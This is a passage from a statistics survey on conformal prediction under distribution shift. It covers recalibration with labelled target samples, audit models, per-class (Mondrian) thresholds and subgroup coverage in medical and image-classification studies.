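| CIFAR-10, mildest | 75.9 / 0.91 | 70.0 / 0.79 | 90.1 / 1.46 | 77.2 / 0.95 | 80.2 / 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, strongest | 30.0 / 0.83 | 29.1 / 0.79 | 78.4 / 4.84 | 38.6 / 1.24 | 80.0 / 5.06 |
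| CIFAR-100, mildest | 75.4 / 4.52 | 42.0 / 0.80 | 93.1 / 15.23 | 94.8 / 17.30 | 79.6 / 5.76 |
| CIFAR-100, strongest | 56.0 / 5.01 | 26.4 / 0.81 | 86.1 / 24.56 | 84.2 / 20.47 | 79.7 / 17.05 |

On CIFAR-100 with the mildest shift, prediction sets calibrated with pseudo-labels covered the true label for 42% of images, compared with 75% for the frozen threshold. The classifier was right 46% of the time, and 72% of the images it misclassified got one-label sets. Pseudo-labels did better than the frozen threshold on MNIST, and Siahkali and colleagues found that they tend to do so when the classifier has a low loss on source data. Angelman and colleagues may have had good results because their classifiers were accurate on the target, or because their score allows larger sets.

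The source-tuned method often covers too much. On CIFAR-10.1, the newer test set of real photographs, it covered 91.8% with 2.3 labels per set, although 1.35 would have been enough for 80%. ECP covered 71.3% there, five points more than the frozen threshold. Random labels become a serious problem with 1,000 classes. If 40% of the images get a random label, the threshold must admit three quarters of those labels to reach a 90% target. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the source-tuned sets contained 508 labels on average.

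ECP's coverage was 15 points too high on CIFAR-100 with the mildest shift and 41 points too low on CIFAR-10 with the strongest. A user without labels from the new domain would not know whether to expect coverage that is too high or too low.

### Confident mistakes

A method that relies only on unlabelled target data cannot guarantee 90% coverage under every shift unless it returns every label for at least 90% of inputs. Two targets can have identical inputs but different true labels, as in the fraud detection example, and the method returns the same sets for both. If some sets leave out a label, the true label could be a missing one for each of those inputs. Coverage would then equal the share of sets that contain every label. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a related problem with separate thresholds for each class.

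The methods in this section avoid such large sets by assuming that a classifier's confidence falls when its errors increase. Suppose a ten-class classifier assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong label on every target image, and 0.01 each to the true label and two others. The entropy is 0.17, so ECP's multiplier stays at 1 and the sets don't change. With a cut-off of 0.10, coverage is zero. Even if a few uncertain images pushed u to its maximum of 2.3, the squared version would lower the cut-off only to 0.019, which is still too high to include the true label. The classifier's high confidence would also give QTC no basis for raising the nominal level, and pseudo-labels would repeat its wrong predictions.

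The CIFAR-10 classifier under the strongest shift comes close to this case. A threshold from labelled target data gave sets of about five labels, half of all the classes, but ECP's sets averaged 1.24 labels and missed the true label for 61% of images. The same danger exists outside image classification, since Lee's boosted trees became more confident on the three supply-chain tasks where coverage collapsed.

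Adaptation could make confident mistakes worse. EACP gives low-entropy predictions the most weight, so a classifier that is confidently wrong would learn mainly from its own errors. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, EACP's prediction sets still omitted the true label for 70% of images.

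## Recalibrating with a small labelled sample from the new domain

Labels from the new domain let the user find confident mistakes, which no method can find in unlabelled data. They also allow a simple correction called *recalibration*. The user keeps the model but replaces the old threshold with one computed from the scores of the true labels in the new sample.

### Why recalibration works under any shift

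Calibrating on labelled cases from the new domain restores the coverage guarantee, because the guarantee only requires that a new case's score be equally likely to hold any rank among the calibration scores. This is true even if the scanner, the patients and the definition of the disease all differ from those in the source domain and the model has become useless.

The labelled cases must be a random sample of the cases the model will be applied to next, or at least exchangeable with them, and the model must not have learned from their labels. If both conditions hold, average coverage is at least 90% without any estimate of the shift's type or size, a guarantee that weighting and the entropy methods can't provide.

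However, recalibration doesn't improve the model. It could do little for the kidney-disease classifiers, which ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance. Only 23.7% of those patients had the disease, so prediction sets that ignore the measurements could contain only "healthy" for every patient and still cover the true label 76.3% of the time. To reach 90% coverage, they would have to include both labels for at least 58% of patients.

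### How many labels a site needs

A finite threshold requires at least (1 − α)/α labelled cases, where 1 − α is the target coverage. This means four cases at an 80% target, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%.

Nine labels are enough for the guarantee, but it holds only on average over possible samples, and a hospital draws one sample and uses the threshold it gives. The Beta distribution introduced earlier gives the risk that this threshold is far off, and a counting argument gives the same figures.

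After recalibrating with 50 labelled cases from the hospital, there is an 11% chance that true coverage is under 85%. The threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores. Let s be the score that 85% of the hospital's cases stay below. True coverage is under 85% only if the threshold is below s, which requires at least 46 of the 50 labelled cases to score below s. Each does so with probability 0.85, and the 11% is the binomial probability that 46 or more do.

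| Labelled target cases | Threshold is the | Chance that true coverage is below 85% | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | highest score | 23% | 13% |
| 20 | 19th smallest | 18% | 7% |
| 50 | 46th | 11% | 2% |
| 100 | 91st | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 181st | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| 500 | 451st | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If 100 hospitals each recalibrated on 50 cases, about 11 would have coverage below 85% without knowing it. A site can lower this risk by choosing a higher score as its threshold. With 50 labels, using the 47th smallest score instead of the 46th cuts the risk from 11% to 4.6% and raises average coverage to 92%. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, a site needs at least 29 labels. With 50, it would have to use the 49th smallest score, which gives 96% coverage on average but larger prediction sets.

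With a small labelled sample, recalibrating straight away is better than testing the old threshold first and recalibrating only if it fails, because the test can easily fail to detect a real loss of coverage. Suppose the old threshold covers 80% of target cases instead of the intended 90%. With 50 labels, a test that rejects the threshold after ten or more uncovered cases has a false-alarm rate of about 2.5% and would detect the gap only 56% of the time. With 100 labels and a false-alarm rate of 4%, a test would detect it 87% of the time.

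### White blood cells from another collection

In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) recalibrated with far more labels than most sites could obtain. Their ensemble of three small convolutional networks sorts images of single blood cells into nine types. They trained, calibrated and tested it on separate groups of patients, 78 in total, and it was about 99% accurate on the test patients.

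The external test used 2,000 images from Raabin-WBC, a public collection photographed with several devices. It has only five of the cell types, so they dropped the others, merged two kinds of neutrophil and rescaled the probabilities. Accuracy was 94%. They then computed a new threshold on 1,000 of the images and tested it on the other 1,000. They also tested the old threshold on all 2,000. The table gives percentages.

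| Target | Coverage, old threshold | Coverage, recalibrated | Empty sets | One label | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 5.4 | 88.2 | 6.4 |
| 90 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 9.8 | 84.0 | 6.2 |
| 80 | 79.7 | 80.4 | 19.6 | 76.4 | 4.0 |

Mehmood and colleagues count the 94.6% coverage as missing the target. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test images, coverage at that level varies by about one percentage point by chance alone, so all three recalibrated figures are consistent with the target coverage.

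The old threshold was almost as good as the recalibrated one, so there was no real coverage gap to fix. The experiment shows that coverage can hold up when accuracy falls by five points, but not how well recalibration works when coverage does drop. The earlier experiments on Camelyon17, CIFAR-10.1 and the pancreatic cohorts are better evidence for that.

With the new threshold, the average set held at least 1.01 labels at the 95% target, 0.96 at 90% and 0.84 at 80%. On the original patients, no set had held more than one label. Mehmood and colleagues would send empty and multi-label sets to a pathologist. These sets make up 12% of cells at the 95% target and 24% at the 80% target, because lowering the target adds more empty sets than it removes multi-label ones.

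These set sizes need checking. A set can contain two labels only if the cut-off probability is 0.5 or lower, so the 196 empty sets at the 80% target belong to images for which no cell type reached 0.5. Mehmood and colleagues report that predictions with a confidence below 0.5 were right less often than that confidence implies, so more than 98 of these 196 images should be misclassified. But the ensemble misclassified only 119 of the 2,000 images, which suggests about 60 in the half used for testing.

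### Toxicity models and newer compounds

Drug chemists have also tested recalibration with data that are closer to the target domain but not drawn from it. In *Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction*, Morger, Svensson and colleagues (2021) used data from the Tox21 challenge, which covered twelve kinds of toxicity and were released in three stages. Models that were valid on the early data did poorly on the last release. Replacing the calibration set with the intermediate release reduced the problem without retraining the models.

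Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues (2022), in *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance*, repeated the test on twelve protein targets linked to toxicity. The measurements came from ChEMBL, a public database that records when each one was published. They sorted the compounds for each target by year and cut them into four parts. For hERG, a heart channel that many drugs block by accident, these were:

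- 2,735 compounds published up to 2012, for training and the original calibration;
- 714 compounds from 2013 and 2014, as a first replacement calibration set;
- 791 compounds from 2015 and 2016, as a second;
- 736 compounds from 2017 to 2020, for testing.

The models were random forests with a separate threshold for toxic and non-toxic compounds and a coverage target of 80%. Morger and colleagues trained 20 forests on different splits of the training data and took the median of their conformal p-values. (A p-value here is the share of calibration cases that fit at least as badly as the new one. The exact guarantee holds for each forest but doesn't carry over to the median.)

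In cross-validation on the older compounds, the models reached their intended coverage. On the newest compounds, coverage dropped sharply for most of the biological targets. Replacing the calibration set with newer compounds generally raised coverage again, in many cases to 80%, but it also increased the share of prediction sets containing both labels, which don't tell the chemist which label applies.

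They also applied models trained on public data to internal measurements from the chemical company BASF. For liver toxicity, they trained on 692 public compounds, recalibrated on 90 older BASF compounds and tested on 50 newer ones. With samples this small, coverage would vary by about seven points around its target even on exchangeable data, so this one result is weak evidence by itself. The consistent improvement across most of the twelve public targets is stronger evidence.

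The replacement calibration set and the test set are not exchangeable, because chemists' interests and laboratory methods kept changing between them. The theorem therefore did not guarantee the recovery in coverage, which was an empirical result. This design is closer to practice than a random split of the target data, because users calibrate on past data and predict future data.

### Adapting the model with the same few labels

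A team with few labels from the new domain may want to use them both to recalibrate and to improve the model. Vision-language models such as CLIP are a common case in medicine. They can classify scans from the names of the diagnoses alone, but developers usually adapt them by training a small layer on a handful of labelled scans per diagnosis.

If the same scans then set the threshold, the guarantee fails. Suppose there are 80 labelled scans, 16 for each of five diagnoses. A layer with several hundred inputs can fit 80 labels almost perfectly. After training, the model might give every scan's true label a probability of at least 0.95. The threshold score is one minus the label's probability, so the threshold would be at most 0.05. A new scan's label then enters the set only if its probability is at least 0.95. No set can hold more than one label, so coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy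 on new scans.

The simplest remedy is to split the labelled scans, using forty to adapt the model and the other forty to set the threshold. This restores the guarantee, but the model learns from only half the labels, and by the counting argument above there is a 13% chance that true coverage is below 85%.

A second remedy keeps all 80 labelled scans for the threshold by adapting the model without labels. The developer pools the calibration scans with the new scans and adjusts the model to them, for example by matching its predictions to the clusters the scans form. Scans from both groups influence the model in the same way, so their scores stay exchangeable. The new scans must be available as a batch, and the model has to be adapted again for each batch. If the model's first guesses are bad, adaptation without labels may make it worse, which would enlarge the prediction sets but not lower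 coverage.

Leave-one-out methods lie between the two. They score each labelled scan with a model adapted on all the others. Coverage is usually close to the target, but the general guarantee is only about 80% for a nominal 90%.

Developers can also use labelled data from elsewhere, such as related tasks or synthetic scans from an image generator. Thousands of such labels reduce the noise in the threshold but don't remove its bias, because a threshold calibrated on synthetic scans is still a frozen threshold, with the generator as the source domain. Measuring that bias requires real labels from the target domain.

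### Audited conformal prediction

Zhou and colleagues leave the old model as it is and use some of the target labels to train a second, simpler one, the *audit model*, to predict whether the old model's top label is right. This is a yes-or-no question, so learning to answer it may take fewer examples than learning the original task again. The procedure for two classes is as follows.

1. Split the labelled target cases at random into two halves.
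2. In the first half, mark each case 1 if the old model's top label is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. Train the audit model on these marks. Its inputs are the case itself and signals from the old model, such as its confidence, its entropy and how far the case lies from the old training data.
4. For any case x, let r(x) be the audit model's estimate that the top label is correct. Replace the old probabilities with r(x) for the top label and 1 − r(x) for the other.
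5. Compute a threshold from the new probabilities on the second half of the labels, in the usual way.

The audit model does not use the labels in the second half, so those cases remain exchangeable with future ones, and marginal coverage holds however bad the audit is. With more than two classes, the remaining 1 − r(x) has to be divided among the other labels. The main experiments do this by counting the true labels in cases where the old model wrongly predicted a given class.

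The old model might give a tissue patch a 0.98 probability of being tumour when the audit model estimates that it is right on such patches only 60% of the time. The new probabilities are then 0.60 for tumour and 0.40 for the other label. Zhou and colleagues use APS with randomisation, which includes the last label at random so that the set's expected total probability equals the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the new set contains both labels 75% of the time and "tumour" alone otherwise. With the old probabilities and the same threshold, the set would contain "tumour" alone 92% of the time and be empty the other 8%.

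Two other versions keep the old probabilities and use r(x) only to form groups. One sets separate thresholds for cases with r(x) above and below 0.7. The other uses five cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9, which produce ten overlapping groups. It then fits a threshold that varies with group membership so that each group reaches its target coverage.

Under their theorem for the groups, coverage among truly unreliable cases can fall below the target by at most (1 + α) times the share of all cases that the audit puts on the wrong side of the cut-off, divided by the share of all cases that are truly unreliable. If a tenth of cases are unreliable and the audit misplaces 2% of all cases, the guarantee for that tenth drops from 90% to 68%.

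### What the audit gained on real images

Zhou and colleagues tested these methods on tumour patches from Camelyon17. They trained the old model on one hospital and built a target with 90% of patches from that hospital and 10% from another. They built a second target from CIFAR-10, with 90% ordinary photographs and 10% with severely reduced contrast.

A test image counts as unreliable if the old model was right on at most a third of its 50 nearest neighbours in a separate labelled set. In the tumour data, only about 2% of test patches are unreliable, judging by how the group averages combine into the overall averages.

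The table shows coverage of the unreliable images in per cent and, after the slash, the average set size over all images. The target coverage is 90%, and each figure is an average over 30 runs. The retrained model has the same architecture as the old one. Every method except plain recalibration uses half of the labels for training and half for setting the threshold.

| Method | Tumour, 200 labels | Tumour, 2,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 200 labels | CIFAR-10, 2,000 labels |
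|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration only | 18 / 1.03 | 24 / 1.04 | 49 / 1.97 | 46 / 1.93 |
| Temperature scaling | 25 / 1.06 | 29 / 1.07 | 57 / 2.59 | 53 / 2.37 |
| Audit, new probabilities | 64 / 1.07 | 90 / 1.03 | 85 / 3.90 | 89 / 3.53 |
| Audit, two groups | 41 / 1.05 | 86 / 1.05 | 78 / 2.80 | 70 / 2.71 |
| Audit, overlapping groups | 75 / 1.12 | 88 / 1.06 | 87 / 3.84 | 80 / 2.70 |
| Retrained model | 86 / 1.39 | 91 / 1.13 | 91 / 9.14 | 81 / 5.59 |

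Overall coverage was between 89% and 93% in all 24 cells. Recalibration by itself reached this range with 200 labels, as expected from the theory, but its prediction sets left out the true label for more than 80% of the unreliable tumour patches.

With 2,000 labels, the audit with new probabilities covered 90% of the unreliable tumour patches, and its average set was slightly smaller than with plain recalibration. Its advantage over plain recalibration grew with the new hospital's share of the target. When that share was 40% and 500 labels were available, the audit's sets averaged 1.09 labels and covered 91% of the unreliable patches, while plain recalibration's sets averaged 1.28 labels and covered 49%.

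The CIFAR-10 results are less attractive. The same version of the audit nearly doubled the average set size, from 1.93 labels to 3.53 with 2,000 target labels, and its sets for unreliable images contained an average of 8.3 of the ten classes. A user can learn from these sets that the classifier can't identify the image, which is useful, but the sets hardly narrow down the answer.

The evaluation also favours the audit somewhat, because both the audit model's inputs and the neighbours used to define unreliable images come from the old network's internal representation. If this representation places an unreliable image among reliable ones, the image would count as reliable in the test.

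For a small site, the main drawback is having to split the labels. With 200 labels, only 100 set the threshold, so the risk that true coverage is below 85% rises from 1.5% to 5.5%. Zhou and colleagues say the method's main limitation when labels are very scarce is that it depends on a good audit model. They suggest leave-one-out methods to use each label twice.

### Recalibrate or retrain

Retraining requires target labels to train the model and more to set the threshold, so it draws on the same limited supply of labels as recalibration. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the prediction sets from a network retrained on 100 CIFAR-10 images contained nine of the ten classes on average. With 1,000 training images they still contained 5.6, compared with 1.9 for the old network with a new threshold.

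On the tumour patches, retraining did much better. With 200 labels in total, it covered 86% of the unreliable patches, more than any version of the audit, but its prediction sets contained both labels for at least 39% of patches. With 2,000 labels, it matched the best audit's coverage with somewhat larger sets.

The comparison puts retraining at a disadvantage because the new network is trained from scratch. Most teams would instead fine-tune the old network, which would probably need fewer labels, but Zhou and colleagues did not include fine-tuning among their baselines.

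They also describe a procedure for choosing between the audit and retraining. Of 1,000 labels, 500 are used to train both, 125 to compare them on the cases the audit flags as unreliable, and 375 to set the final threshold. The procedure picks the audit only if its coverage on those cases is significantly higher, and otherwise uses the retrained model. The comparison needs its own labels because using the final 375 both to choose the method and to set the threshold would break the coverage guarantee.

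It makes sense to recalibrate first, since that needs the fewest labels, and then check the sizes of the prediction sets. If the sets are small enough to use, the model doesn't need retraining yet.

### How recalibration fails

Recalibration can restore coverage but produce prediction sets too large to be useful, as it did on the new camera locations. Users then need a better model or a different score.

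Labels often come from the cases that are easiest to label, which can make measured coverage too high. Suppose the prediction sets cover 97.5% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of the labelled sample is easy, measured coverage is 90%. If only 60% of future cases are easy, true coverage is 82.5%, and you can't detect the difference from the labelled sample alone.

A team can avoid the problem by choosing cases to label at random from those that arrive. It can also oversample the kinds of case it worries about, as long as it records the sampling probabilities. It can then calculate the weights for the weighted threshold exactly instead of estimating them. Neither approach helps when labels are missing for reasons related to the outcome, as with patients who never return for the test needed to diagnose them.

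The Raabin-WBC images, for example, contain a mix of cell types that no laboratory would see. Each of the five types makes up about a fifth of the images, whereas in healthy blood neutrophils are usually more than half of the white cells and basophils about 1%. Based on the ensemble's accuracy on each type, its overall accuracy would be about two points lower on a natural mix. A threshold for a working laboratory should be set using cells in their natural proportions.

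Mehmood and colleagues' original calibration set held 1,282 cell images from about six patients. Images from one patient share a stain, a smear and a disease, so they carry less information than the same number of independent images. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two images from the same patient. With 214 images per patient and a correlation of only 0.05, the 1,282 images are equivalent to about 110 independent ones. Ten images from each of 100 patients would be equivalent to about 690, with less labelling work.

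If the data keep drifting, a new threshold starts to go out of date as soon as the user sets it. Collecting labels over a longer period reduces the noise but makes the average label older. Suppose a site labels 20 cases a month and coverage with a fixed threshold falls by half a percentage point a month. Labels from the last three months give 60 cases, with a typical error of 3.9 points from noise and a bias of about 0.75 points from the labels' age. Labels from the last two years give 480 cases, with 1.4 points of noise and six points of bias. A window of six or seven months has the lowest total error, about three points.

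Real drift is seldom this steady, and a window chosen in advance can't account for a sudden change like the one in the supply-chain records. A site can keep labelling a few random cases each month and count the misses, but at 20 labels a month it would take several months to reliably detect a ten-point gap in coverage.

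## Coverage of individual classes and groups

Recalibration brings average coverage back to its target, but some classes or patients can still have prediction sets that almost never contain the true answer. If a class makes up 1% of cases, its coverage can fall from 90% to zero and lower average coverage by only 0.9 points.

Such gaps exist without any shift, as with the rare plant species in PlantNet-300k. Fillioux and colleagues also report worst-class coverage for their foundation models. With the threshold score on ordinary ImageNet photographs, marginal coverage was 90% for all three models, but coverage for the worst of the 1,000 classes was only 41% to 44%. On the drawings of ImageNet-R, worst-class coverage fell to 28% for DINOv2-B and 20% for VICReg and stayed at 42% for CLIP. When there are many small classes, the lowest coverage is always low partly by chance. But ImageNet-R has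 only 200 classes, which should raise the minimum, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall.

### One bad class behind a good average

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, July 2026) measures class coverage under six shifts. Three involve recognising people's actions from the movement of their skeletons. The source is NTU RGB+D 60, a dataset with 60 kinds of action, and the targets are new people, new camera angles, and N-UCLA, a dataset with five of the same actions recorded by a different sensor. In the other three, CLIP classifies images given only the class names. The images change from clean to noisy in CIFAR-100, from clipart to photographs in Office-Home, and from sketches to photographs in DomainNet.

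All six use the threshold score and a 90% target. Han and colleagues averaged each class's coverage over ten random splits of the data. In the table, the figure before the slash uses one source threshold for all classes. The figure after it uses a separate source threshold for each class, a method the next subsection explains. The "weakest tenth" is the mean coverage of the 10% of classes with the lowest coverage.

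| Shift | Classes | Marginal coverage (%) | Weakest tenth (%) | Worst class (%) | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU, new people | 60 | 88.1 / 88.1 | 73.5 / 81.0 | 69.9 / 77.2 | 3.85 / 4.74 |
| NTU, new camera angles | 60 | 92.4 / 92.8 | 82.6 / 89.7 | 80.3 / 87.5 | 4.17 / 5.21 |
| NTU to N-UCLA | 5 | 50.1 / 49.4 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 100 | 83.8 / 82.4 | 56.4 / 70.6 | 38.7 / 66.9 | 2.56 / 3.61 |
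| Office-Home, clipart to photographs | 65 | 98.1 / 97.4 | 81.5 / 89.3 | 19.2 / 86.4 | 1.56 / 3.31 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2 / 94.5 | 86.9 / 78.0 | 45.6 / 61.7 | 4.88 / 13.93 |

On Office-Home, the marginal coverage of 98.1% suggests that the sets are larger than necessary, but coverage for one class is only 19%. The failure is limited to that class. The seven classes in the weakest tenth have a mean coverage of 81.5%, so the other six average about 92%. If the worst class has an average share of the photographs, it accounts for about two thirds of all misses. Each class has about 34 test photographs per split, so chance could lower coverage for the worst of the 65 classes to around 80%, but not to 19%.

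In the shift from NTU to N-UCLA, even average coverage is only 50.1%. The prediction sets for one of the five actions never contain the true label, and at least 28% of the recordings get an empty set.

### A separate threshold for each class

The separate thresholds for plant species and for patients' outcomes in earlier sections are examples of *Mondrian calibration*, which divides the calibration data into cells, such as classes or patient groups, and computes a threshold for each. When the cells are classes, the method compares each candidate label with that class's threshold, so prediction doesn't require the true class.

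With a separate threshold for each class, the guarantee holds for each class as long as its calibration cases are exchangeable with its future cases. A shift can break that condition. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, separate thresholds calibrated on source data had three different outcomes.

They helped on four of the six shifts. On Office-Home, coverage of the worst class rose from 19.2% to 86.4%, while the average prediction set doubled in size. On CIFAR-100 and the two shifts within NTU, coverage of the weakest tenth rose by an average of 5 to 12 points over the ten splits, and it rose in every split.

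Separate thresholds made no difference in the move from NTU to N-UCLA. The new sensor probably raised the true-label scores so much that every threshold from NTU was too strict, whether shared or separate.

On DomainNet, separate thresholds for each class made the sets almost three times as large and lowered coverage in the weakest tenth of classes. The worst class gained 16 points, but mean coverage across the 35 weakest classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. This drop occurred in all ten splits, so it was not an accident of sampling. It probably happened because CLIP recognises photographs more easily than sketches, so a shared threshold set on sketches gives most classes more coverage than required on photographs. Separate thresholds are stricter for classes that CLIP recognises easily as sketches, and some of these then lose too much coverage on photographs. The thresholds are looser for classes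 that are hard to recognise as sketches, which adds wrong labels to many sets.

The same remedy raised coverage for the weakest tenth by 14 points on one image shift and lowered it by 9 on another. Han and colleagues conclude that the source thresholds can't be used to predict which will happen, though six shifts are a small sample.

### Two targets that look the same without labels

The section on unlabelled data argued that no method can guarantee average coverage under every shift without target labels unless most of its prediction sets contain every label. Han and colleagues prove a version for individual classes that holds even with unlimited labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target inputs. The right threshold for a class depends on the scores of its members in the target data, but unlabelled data doesn't show which inputs belong to the class.

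An example with made-up numbers shows how the proof works. Two targets contain the same images, 10% of which are blurred. The score for "kettle" is low on sharp images of kettles and high on every blurred image.

- In the first target, kettles make up 10% of all images, and all of them are sharp. The blurred images show other objects.
- In the second target, the same sharp images show kettles, and every blurred image shows a kettle too. Half of all kettles are therefore blurred.

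The first target needs a low threshold for "kettle" and the second a high one. A method without target labels receives the same information in both cases, so it must return the same sets. To cover 90% of kettles in the second target, it has to include "kettle" for at least 80% of the blurred images, even if it covers every sharp kettle (50% + 0.8 × 50% = 90%). In the first target, these inclusions are all wrong and add 0.08 labels to the average set. Using more unlabelled images or choosing sets at random would not help. Han and colleagues also simulated 180 pairs of such targets. The method's output was identical within each pair, and the increase in average set size matched the formula to within 0.006.

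The proof shows that no method can, without target labels, cover every class under every possible shift while keeping the sets as small as each target allows. Coverage alone is still possible, because a set with every label always contains the true one. Methods without target labels may also still work on a particular shift, and separate source thresholds did help on Office-Home. The extra set size that the proof shows is necessary can also be small, as in the kettle example.

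### What a stated type of shift allows

A guarantee is possible when the user can justify an assumption that links the target to the source, because the assumption rules out one target in each such pair.

Under pure label shift, each class keeps its distribution of scores, so thresholds set separately for each class on source data keep their full coverage guarantee. In simulations by Han and colleagues with 10 and 60 classes, these thresholds gave a marginal coverage of about 90%, and coverage of the worst class averaged 89%. Weighting the calibration cases by how common their inputs are in the target is the right correction for covariate shift, but here it lowered coverage of the worst class to between 80% and 87%. Assuming the wrong type of shift can therefore reduce coverage. A single shared threshold did almost as well as separate ones, so the simulations support the theory but don't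 show that separate thresholds were necessary.

Under pure covariate shift, each class can have its own weighted threshold, computed from that class's calibration cases. This requires the same conditions as ordinary importance weighting.

Under the weaker assumption that the inputs within each class move only a limited distance, *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* derives only a lower bound on target coverage, based on that distance and the classifier's loss on the source data. Unlabelled data can't fully verify this assumption or the stronger ones.

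### The price of a guarantee for every class

When no assumption can be justified, Han and colleagues recommend a *labelled audit*, which computes each class's threshold from labelled target cases of that class. Ordinary Mondrian calibration on target data does this too, but it guarantees 90% coverage only on average over possible calibration samples. With 19 labels for each of 60 classes, each threshold has a 42% chance of giving true coverage below 90%, so about 25 classes would fall short. The audit is designed to give at least 90% coverage in all classes at once, with 95% confidence.

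1. Share the tolerated risk among the classes. Han and colleagues allow each class a risk of 0.05/(2 × 60), or 1 in 2,400. (The 2 reserves half of the total risk for a separate bound on how far coverage can exceed 90%.)
2. For each class, sort the scores of its m labelled target cases.
3. Find the lowest rank k for which m draws, each with a 90% chance of success, produce k or more successes with a probability of at most 1 in 2,400. The k-th smallest score is the threshold.
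4. If even the highest score fails this test, set the threshold to infinity, so that every set contains the class.

A class's threshold is finite only when its highest score passes, which requires 0.9^m to be at most 1/2,400, where m is the number of labels in the class. Since 0.9^73 is about 1/2,190 and 0.9^74 is about 1/2,430, each class needs 74 labels, or 4,440 in total. Ordinary Mondrian calibration needs nine per class.

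Finite thresholds can still be very loose. The next table shows the audit on the NTU shift to new people. The second and third columns follow from the procedure, and the last column gives the measured set size relative to that of ordinary Mondrian calibration on the same target labels.

| Labels per class | Threshold is the | Average true coverage of a class | Set size relative to ordinary calibration |
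|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | highest score | 98.8% | 4.4 |
| 99 | 98th smallest | 98.0% | 2.9 |
| 149 | 146th | 97.3% | 2.3 |

With 79 labels per class, the audit gives each class nearly 99% coverage on average so that all 60 classes are likely to have at least 90%. Keeping every class between 90% and 95% would take far more labels, about 1,400 per class or 84,000 in total by a normal approximation.

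Han and colleagues prove that the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to log K/ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the tolerated error in the thresholds, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. For the lower bound, they pair up the classes and give each pair a hidden coin flip that decides which of the two needs the higher threshold. Anyone with accurate thresholds could work out every flip, and getting all of them right takes more labels per pair than getting one right. The result applies when the user fixes the number of labels per class beforehand, so it leaves open whether labelling in stages could take fewer labels.

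Users usually can't choose how many labels each class gets, because they learn a case's class only by labelling it. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed 91 labels for a finite threshold, or 31,395 in total. When the same number of labels came from a random stream in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, an average of 59% of the thresholds were infinite. The simulation suggests that such a stream needs about 184,000 labels for a 90% chance that every threshold is finite.

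Ordinary Mondrian calibration on the target needs fewer resources but can do worse than using no target labels. With 19 labels per class on the same NTU shift, coverage in the weakest tenth of classes was 75.7% and the prediction sets held 7.0 labels. Separate source thresholds reached 79.3% with 4.6 labels. Target labels gave better results only from about 42 per class. Even thresholds from the full pool of target labels reached only 83.6% on this measure, because the weakest tenth always includes classes that did badly by chance in the test. Audited conformal prediction has a narrower goal than either method, since it protects the cases on which the old model tends to fail rather than every class.

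### Patient groups without a shift

In medicine, groups of interest such as those defined by age, sex or skin type are often known before the prediction, so Mondrian calibration can use them as cells. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), a common reason for low coverage in a minority group, even without shift, is that a model with few training examples from that group is less accurate or less well calibrated for it.

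Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, studied skin type with Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. Its labels include Fitzpatrick skin type, from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The researchers trained a ResNet-18 and compared APS using a single threshold with APS using a separate threshold for each skin type. All the photographs came from the same collection, so the experiment involved no shift.

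At a 90% target, their measure of the coverage difference between skin types was 2.6 points with one threshold and 2.4 points with separate thresholds. The same measure for set size rose from 3.5 labels to 9.7. They call the measure an average over pairs of skin types, but their formula divides by the number of types instead of the number of pairs. If they computed it that way, the reported values for six types are 2.5 times the true averages, and the true average coverage difference is about one point in both cases.

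The coverage gap at this target was thus already small, and separate thresholds mainly made the set sizes less equal. Type 6 makes up about 4% of the collection, or some 660 photographs across training, calibration and testing. Even with 200 of them in the test set, the standard error of its coverage would be two points, so the experiment could not have detected a small gap. At a 50% target the gap was larger, and separate thresholds reduced it from 5.9 points to 4.5.

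Other studies differ on how large such gaps are. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports fairly stable coverage across patient subgroups on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images, and on images of oral cancer, though set sizes varied. In *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (2026), a study of dosing for the blood thinner warfarin, conformal intervals covered about 90% of patients overall, but coverage was below the target for every ancestry label likely to include Black patients, and 20 to 30 percentage points below for the smallest of these labels.

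The warfarin model's predicted doses were about as accurate for Black patients as for others, so a check of average error would not have revealed the coverage problem. The intervals had the same width for everyone, although the spread of the errors differed between groups. A method that adjusts the interval width to each patient came closer to the target coverage for these groups.

Separate thresholds can close such gaps, but they widen the intervals. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) predicts how the volume of brain regions changes over time. With a single threshold, coverage was too low for some diagnoses and for some carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Calibrating each group separately widened these patients' intervals and restored coverage.

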